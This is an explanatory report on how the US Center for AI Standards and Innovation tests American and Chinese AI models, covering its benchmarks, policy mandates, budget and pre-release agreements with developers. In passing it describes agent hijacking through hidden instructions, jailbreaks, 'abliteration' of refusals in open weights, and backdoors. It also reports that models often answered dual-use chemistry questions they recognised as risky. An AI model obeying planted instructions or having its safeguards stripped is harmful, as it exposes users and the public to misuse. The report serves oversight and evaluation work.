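# How the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation Evaluates American and Chinese AI Models for National Security Risks

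## What CAISI is and how it tests an AI model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the capabilities and national security risks of advanced American and Chinese AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it, gave it new tasks and renamed it CAISI, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing.

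In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By October the unit had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still belongs to NIST, though perhaps more loosely than before. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. The unit's five assessments of Chinese models, published between September 2025 and July 2026, all use the older name, CAISI.

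CAISI cannot issue regulations. NIST's page for the unit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards for industry. Shortly before the 2025 renaming, Lutnick said of the models his department would check, "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI therefore cannot make a company hand over a model, and a poor result does not by itself keep a model off the market. It can measure models, publish results, and share its findings and methods with other agencies.

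### What an evaluation consists of

CAISI tests large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text one small piece (a "token") at a time. Evaluating a model means giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, under fixed conditions, then scoring the results and comparing the scores with those of other models.

The fullest public account of how CAISI tests a model is the appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI measured the abilities of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with nine benchmarks in hacking (which CAISI calls "cyber"), software engineering, science and mathematics. Some of these resemble exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice biology, chemistry and physics questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Others are closer to practical work. For example, SWE-Bench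 Verified gives the model a real software project and a description of a fault in it, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

Public benchmarks like these two can overstate a model's ability because their questions, and often their answers, are on the internet. A developer may include them in the training data, on purpose or not, and the model then does well on tasks it has already seen. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The remedy is a held-out benchmark, which its makers keep private. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and counted two of them as held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built itself and in which the model must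 rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A limited number of third parties may have seen the semi-private tasks.

When CAISI keeps a benchmark private, outsiders cannot inspect the questions or rerun the test, so they have to trust CAISI that the tasks are fair. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This is partly reassuring because it would rule out the most obvious way to make a Chinese model look bad.

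Once CAISI has its tasks, it runs the model on them. For an exam question, CAISI sends the question and reads the reply. For a task like software repair, it runs the model as an agent. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, repeatedly lets the model call tools such as a command line, shows it the results, and asks for the next step. CAISI uses a standard scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, a testing toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

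An agent could go on trying for a very long time, so CAISI sets a budget in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

The formula includes the last term because an agent typically rereads its whole history at every step, so total input grows far faster than anything else. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct tokens of code and error messages, and accumulates 10 million tokens of total input through rereading. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 492,000 tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allows for SWE-Bench Verified. The limit is one million for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles.

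Such details affect the scores. CAISI says its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task), scaffold and token budget. It also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out an answer format that Z.ai recommends. Because a benchmark score depends on the setup as well as the model, comparing two evaluators' figures for the same model can mislead. Comparisons within CAISI's own figures are safer, because it controls the scaffold and the budget across models.

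CAISI scores models mechanically where it can. PortBench runs hidden test cases on the rewritten tool and reports the percentage that pass. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can attack the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. It gives credit for up to 16 steps, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Free-text answers are harder to mark, so CAISI often uses another AI model to grade them. On CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions, the grader records whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, so a detailed wrong answer to a dangerous question would look as bad as a detailed correct one.

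CAISI runs reference models on the same tasks as the model it is evaluating, because a score means little without a comparison. Its first published evaluation of Chinese models compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The most interesting comparison is usually with frontier models, which in ordinary use are those among the most capable when they come out. In its charts over time, CAISI uses a narrower definition, counting a model as frontier if its estimated ability is greater than that of every earlier model from the same country. It estimates ability with item response theory, a method from exam design that calculates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Under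 this definition, a model can be at the Chinese frontier and well behind the American one. CAISI used other categories in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, where it wrote of a "domestic frontier" and a "global open-weight model frontier".

### Why open weights matter

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them, and users send their requests to the developer's service or to a licensed host. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, but the strongest American models are closed, so CAISI reaches them through cloud services. The Chinese models that CAISI has assessed are open-weight, so it can test them without asking anyone in China.

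CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models used for comparison from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It did not use services hosted by Z.ai, DeepSeek or other companies. CAISI does not give a reason in the report, but running the models itself prevents the developer from seeing the questions, which matters for a held-out benchmark, and from changing the model during the test.

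When CAISI hosts a model itself, a configuration mistake could make the model look weaker than it is. CAISI therefore used the settings that the developer recommends. It ran GLM-5.2 with its weights compressed from 16 bits to 8, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. It then checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran this check only on GPQA-Diamond.

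In this way, CAISI tests the model as a company or a hacker would run it on their own machines. It warns that testing Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, did not follow the usual pattern. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment before then, on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of hacking tests. The institutes say this was "due to the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", but they do not describe the setup. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

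### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to try to stop their models from helping with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model's weights. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that the provider runs around the model to block requests before they reach it or answers before they reach the user.

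Open weights remove much of this protection. The download doesn't include the system-level filters, so whoever runs the model decides whether to have any. The model keeps its trained-in refusals, but a user can remove them with techniques such as "abliteration", which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing. However well they resist clever prompts, safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", as CAISI (2026) put it in its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI therefore treats its misuse tests on such models, which use only prompts, as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

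CAISI also tests different versions of the American closed models depending on what it is measuring. To measure ability, it ran them with their system-level safeguards switched off, a version the public cannot get, so that a filter would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. To measure security and resistance to misuse, it switched the filters back on for the American models and tested the Chinese ones without any, as they would be if someone hosted them privately. That choice is realistic, but some of the difference in results may come from the filters rather than the training. In both cases CAISI left the model-level safeguards in place. A model that refused a hacking task would then score as if it had failed, so the ability figures for models that refuse such tasks may be a little low.

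### The published assessments of Chinese models

CAISI usually calls Chinese models "PRC models", after the People's Republic of China. In the table, agent hijacking means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

| Models and developer | Published by, and when | Kinds of test |
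|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | NIST, 30 September 2025 | Ability in hacking, software engineering, science and general knowledge, and mathematics; running cost; agent hijacking; jailbreaks; repetition of Communist Party narratives; adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | Ability in the same four fields; censorship in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic; downloads |
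| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | Ability in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics; months behind the American frontier; running cost |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | Ability in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics; agent hijacking; refusal of harmful cyber and biology requests, with and without jailbreaks |
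| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | Hacking only: writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and attacking a simulated company network; whether safeguards got in the way |

Only the first assessment covers the whole range. Hacking is the only field that appears in all five, and the test for Communist Party narratives appears in the two from 2025 but in none from 2026. CAISI published its assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 about a month after each model's release, while the Kimi K3 assessment took a week. Four of the five pages carry a later revision date, ranging from a day after publication (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to seven weeks after (the first DeepSeek evaluation).

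No assessment of a Chinese model later than the one of Kimi K3 has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that there has been none. The news section of NIST's page for CAISI is not a complete list, because on 24 November 2026 it featured the GLM-5.2 assessment but not the Kimi K3 one. CAISI has continued to work on test methods. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISI. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, NIST asks for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

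## What the AI Action Plan told CAISI to do

CAISI's instructions come mainly from two mid-2025 documents. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the unit its new name and a list of tasks. On 23 July, the White House published the AI Action Plan. Much of the plan's text on CAISI follows Lutnick's list almost word for word, but the plan adds the task of studying how closely Chinese models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points.

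### Lutnick's tasks of June 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI the AI industry's main government contact for testing and set it six tasks, some of which concern American companies. CAISI was to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would also lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "unclassified" left room for other agencies to run secret tests, an option the administration used in 2026.

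Lutnick also wanted CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. He wanted it to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a system and can trigger later. CAISI would do all of this with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

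The remaining task, which has little to do with testing, was to represent the United States internationally, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. This gives CAISI an interest in American models doing well when it compares them with Chinese ones. That doesn't mean CAISI skews its results, but it is a good reason to look at its methods as well as the headline figures.

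Commentators disagreed about how much Lutnick had changed. In an opinion piece the day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) called the statement "somewhat contradictory" because CAISI would hold AI systems to national security standards, yet Lutnick had promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". Lutnick probably meant the rules he had just accused earlier officials of imposing "under the guise of national security", in which case the contradiction is mostly loose drafting. A month later, Carvao argued more broadly that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less concerned. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie relayed the view that the institute's "core mission" was continuing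 under a new name with support from both parties.

The task list contains some support for both sides. Voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers remained after the name change, while the instructions on foreign regulation and American dominance fit Carvao's account.

### The plan's clauses on CAISI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, which it calls pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. CAISI appears in all three. These are the instructions behind its evaluations:

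1. Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI leads, and agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons contribute. The clause has no reference to a model's release, so it covers testing before or after.

2. Assess the security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that could arise when American businesses and critical infrastructure use adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". CAISI leads this too, with the national security agencies.

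3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition.

4. Conduct research on frontier models from the People's Republic of China, testing them for censorship and for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the evaluations "as appropriate".

5. Build, maintain and update evaluations related to national security, together with national security agencies and research institutions. Federal agencies, CAISI among them, should also give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.

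Although the plan focused on China, the White House also wanted the government to test American models. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, officials can use tests of an American model's hacking ability to forecast Chinese hacking ability, and can estimate roughly how much warning they have from how many months Chinese models trail. The forecast assumes that Chinese developers follow the same path.

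The plan puts its instructions on foreign influence and on capability comparisons in a single recommendation. The White House thus treated a Chinese model's mathematics score, or the number of people downloading it, as part of a security assessment. This makes some sense, because a flaw or backdoor matters more in a model that many companies use, and companies are more likely to use a model that is good and cheap. But a high score is not itself evidence of a security problem.

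The AI Action Plan did not define "malign foreign influence" or what counts as an adversary's AI system. The second question is hard to settle when an American company downloads a Chinese model, modifies it and runs it on American servers.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in an archive of AI policy documents, lists smaller jobs for CAISI besides the evaluations. CAISI was to help write guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. It would join the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and help organise a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The plan also gave CAISI a part in sharing threat information with operators of critical infrastructure, setting standards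 for high-security data centres, advising on responses to AI incidents, and collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects. These jobs would make CAISI a technical adviser to much of the federal government, and they take time from the few people who test models.

### Where the clause on Party talking points stands

The plan's security clauses are on page 22, under a heading about evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The clause on Communist Party talking points is on page 4, under "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The list under that heading also includes two recommendations about domestic politics. One is for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks, and the other is for the government to buy large language models only from developers whose systems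 are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

The White House introduced the test for Chinese Communist Party narratives as a matter of speech and values. Whether a model repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan does not show how well it resists hackers. When CAISI reports both results together, as it did in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, a reader may mistake a censorship score for a security finding. The line between the two is somewhat blurred, though, because the phrase "malign foreign influence" in the plan's security part could plausibly cover propaganda.

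The free-speech recommendations also treat the two countries differently. CAISI examines Chinese models for political alignment, whereas the recommendation on ideological bias applies to American developers through federal purchasing. The plan does not task CAISI with measuring how much American models repeat the American government's positions, though CAISI may still run American models for comparison.

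Of the plan's recommendations on evaluating models, only the one on Chinese Communist Party talking points includes publishing the results, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves that choice to the government. Lutnick's tasks for CAISI don't require it to publish test results either. CAISI has published findings on hacking, hijacking and misuse of Chinese models, but neither document requires this, so it could stop.

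### A recommendation without legal force over companies

The plan is a set of recommendations, not a law or regulation. The White House's introduction describes the contents as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", and every list of tasks is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". AGORA labels the plan "enacted", but this can only mean that the administration adopted it, because Congress never voted on it. AGORA also notes that the plan applies primarily to the government and not to the private sector.

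The Commerce Department answers to the president, so a White House recommendation carries weight there. But a later president could easily drop the Action Plan, as President Trump rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI soon after taking office. The plan's clauses on CAISI provide no money, and only one sets a timetable, an instruction to hold two meetings a year.

Companies owe CAISI nothing under the plan. No clause empowers CAISI to delay a release, fine a company or ban a model.

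CAISI's findings could still contribute to binding rules made by others, and both 2025 documents point to ways this might happen. The Commerce Department expected CAISI to work regularly with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The Action Plan suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. Regulators might then use a CAISI test method as the standard in a binding rule, though CAISI had no power to write such rules itself. Neither document contains a schedule or a mechanism for this.

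### The 2026 order on testing before release

Trump changed the division of labour on 2 June 2026 by signing an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order begins by crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but it also set up a government process for examining the most capable models before their public release.

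According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The same agencies would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the government could have early access to models for up to 30 days, and companies should consider whether to allow for that in their release schedules.

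Trump's staff had proposed a stronger order that gave the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, and Trump later signed a version with a shorter period in private. The adopted order also disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

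The order looks like a partial demotion for CAISI. The Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyber risks, but the order gave three other agencies control of the classified cyber benchmarks and the definition of a covered model. This is compatible with Lutnick's list, which had confined CAISI to unclassified work. But JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* names Commerce among the departments in the relevant section, and a Reuters report carried by CNA in October described CAISI as playing a role in the framework.

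The size of that role is hard to establish. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The classified benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, so the order appears to have left the plan's other instructions unchanged, including those on biological and chemical risks and on Chinese models.

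Lawyers soon questioned whether the framework would stay voluntary. Skadden thought it "could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight". The full title of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) refers to "mandatory implications", and the firm pointed to the NSA-run benchmarks and government-managed review window that the order creates. Once agencies have a threshold, a test and a waiting period, Congress would only need to make compliance mandatory. But Trump cut the window by two thirds before signing and expressly disclaimed licensing, so any such move would go against the administration's stated position.

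A year before the order, Lutnick had told CAISI to reach testing agreements with developers. Those agreements, covered in the next section, gave the government a way to see models early. Ropes & Gray also called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, which seems a little too strong given those earlier agreements.

### Proposals in Congress

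CAISI has no statute of its own. Two weeks after the executive order, Republicans on the House Science Committee had drafted a bill that would give it one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The 16 June draft still has blanks for the sponsor's name and the bill number, and the provisions described below are not law.

The bill would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. (One line at the end still has the existing name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Its duties resemble the Action Plan's: voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of models from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and regular comparison of the two sides' capabilities. There are some notable differences:

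- The centre could run classified evaluations as well as unclassified ones, which would remove the limit in Lutnick's list.
- The director would have a seat in White House discussions between agencies on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- The duties include assessing "malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, but not Communist Party talking points or censorship.
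- Publishing an evaluation would be optional.

The bill would also keep the centre from becoming a regulator. The director would have no power to make or enforce rules. Information that a company supplied would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, the centre could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activity. This would largely prevent test results from leading to later rules, at least for American companies that cooperate. These protections would probably not cover a Chinese model that CAISI downloads, because the developer has not supplied anything to the director.

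The draft would authorise up to $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay. The section would expire five years after enactment.

A broader bipartisan proposal, also only a discussion draft, was circulating at about the same time. It would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

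### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments that Trump called self-policing. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, to keep an internal team checking that those controls work, and to accept outside audits and evaluations.

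The accord overlaps with the voluntary testing in CAISI's mandate but doesn't replace it. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked "what role does government testing actually play" if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms. One answer is that a company can restrict or drop an evaluator it pays, while a government tester doesn't depend on the company for its income. CAISI still needs the company's agreement to see an unreleased model, though. By that date, the administration had not said how it would check that the signatories kept their word.

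Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments could also have legal consequences, because they can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The paper mainly covers the order, issued the same day, that led to CAISI's latest change of name. That order started a 60-day process for drafting a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which only Congress could adopt, but it did not amend any statute or impose any duty on companies.

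On 4 October, Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the listed leaders is from the Commerce Department. Crowell & Moring says the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

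The task force may create new work for CAISI or give that work to another body. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently and was "not just going to sit around and wait". He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. CAISI has the experience to do the checking, but it has never had enforcement powers.

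### Money, staff and directors

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. The draft House bill would double CAISI's budget, bringing it to about a quarter of the British figure. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support.

The Action Plan called on agencies to recruit leading researchers, but CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still acting director, and other staff had also left.

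White House involvement grew over the same period. About six months before October, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a signatory of the Action Plan, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI, CNA reported. The invitation would have been in or near the month when the first director started and left, though CNA does not connect the two. Under the planned move to the White House, three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

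By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. An informal arrangement needs no statute or executive order, and CAISI formally remained part of NIST. Some critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI the attention and money it lacks. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models face a slightly different risk, because an administration that presents AI as a race has an interest in the results.

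CAISI had begun publishing less before these reports appeared. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. That fits the absence of any known assessment of a Chinese model after July, although NIST did publish a draft on measuring uplift in November. CAISI may also have kept testing models and sharing the results within the government, as its instructions allow.

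## Voluntary testing of American models before release

CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, whereas it can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission. The Action Plan asked for this pre-release testing, which CAISI does under voluntary agreements with companies. The agreements let it examine models that hardly anyone outside the company has used, often without their usual safeguards. The public learns very little about the results.

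### The agreements

CAISI's first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No agreement with a sixth developer is publicly known.

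NIST said the renegotiated terms reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but it did not list the changes. One may concern the purpose of the tests. NIST expects the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which closely follows the wording of Lutnick's 2025 task list. Testing an American model therefore helps officials judge the American lead over China as well as measure the model's dangers. Unreleased models are especially useful for judging that lead because they give officials an early look at where the American frontier is heading.

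Anthropic offered more on 30 June 2026, after a dispute with the government over its newest models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to new models that "materially advance" the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Anthropic did not say who decides which models meet that standard, so presumably it does. The company also promised to assign technical staff to work beside the government's testers, provide computing power for their research, and notify officials when it found significant jailbreaks.

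### How a test runs

A test begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model before launch. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This keeps testers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill. Depending on what the developer removes, these versions can have fewer safeguards than the American models in CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models, which still had their trained-in refusals.

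The testers also need the version with its safeguards on, because that is what the public will use. If a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards and 3 with them, the 57-task difference roughly measures how much the safeguards block and how much an attacker could gain by defeating them completely. These numbers may not hold for the released version if the company continues training the model or changes its filters after the test.

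The main risk areas are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and CAISI probably tests for them with much the same methods it uses on Chinese models. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, gives an idea of what a chemical test can measure. Its questions are about ordinary laboratory work that could also serve a harmful purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models didn't refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit. These are Scale's own results, not findings from CAISI's pre-release tests.

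Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. Evaluators used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to read every step it took. This takes much more work than scoring answers to exam questions, and CAISI has few staff.

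The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Classified settings probably matter most for weapons, because a question about a real weapon design, or its correct answer, may be secret. Lutnick had told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, which is consistent with classified testing if CAISI manages the relationship with the company and cleared staff from other agencies help with the secret parts.

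After the test, CAISI can share its findings with the developer. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix a flaw, delay the launch or do nothing. The agreements also cover tests after release, which are useful because new jailbreaks may defeat safeguards that worked earlier.

Since June 2026, developers have had a second channel for models with advanced hacking abilities. CAISI has only indirect influence there. Trump's executive order requires the three agencies in charge of the classified cyber tests only to consult the director of NIST, as Alston & Bird explain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The government's 30-day window comes before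 the developer first gives the model to "trusted partners", companies selected for early access. This timing matters because developers now give some of their strongest hacking models only to selected partners.

The administration announced on 3 August that the framework for this second channel was final, but it did not disclose the measures it would use or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

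### What the public has learned

NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations in its work with American developers, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. If the count starts with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two evaluations a month.

The figure shows that companies use the arrangement regularly, but it does not measure what the tests found. NIST had just described both pre-release and post-release testing, so "such evaluations" may include both. CAISI may also have tested some models more than once, which would mean fewer than 40 models. NIST did not name the models or say how many of the tests turned up a problem.

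In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in the two companies' systems, and that the companies had made specific improvements as a result. NIST left the details to the companies, which described the changes on their own websites.

Two government institutes found flaws, and the companies fixed them and said so publicly, which is good evidence that the testing can help. It is weaker evidence of how safe the systems were overall. Companies have much more reason to publicise flaws they have fixed than flaws they haven't, so a record that consists mainly of company posts will lean towards successes. We also can't tell from it how often CAISI raised a concern and the company disagreed.

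The June 2026 framework does not require companies or the government to publish the results of a review, or even to say whether a company took part, CBS News reported. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Keeping individual test tasks secret makes sense, because a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn from them. Publishing the name of a tested model, the general risk areas and a summary verdict seems less likely to cause such harm. CAISI published much more than that about Chinese models, including scores, token budgets and the settings it used.

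### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The government intervened directly in a release ten days after Trump signed the order. CAISI's testing does not appear to have been the cause.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

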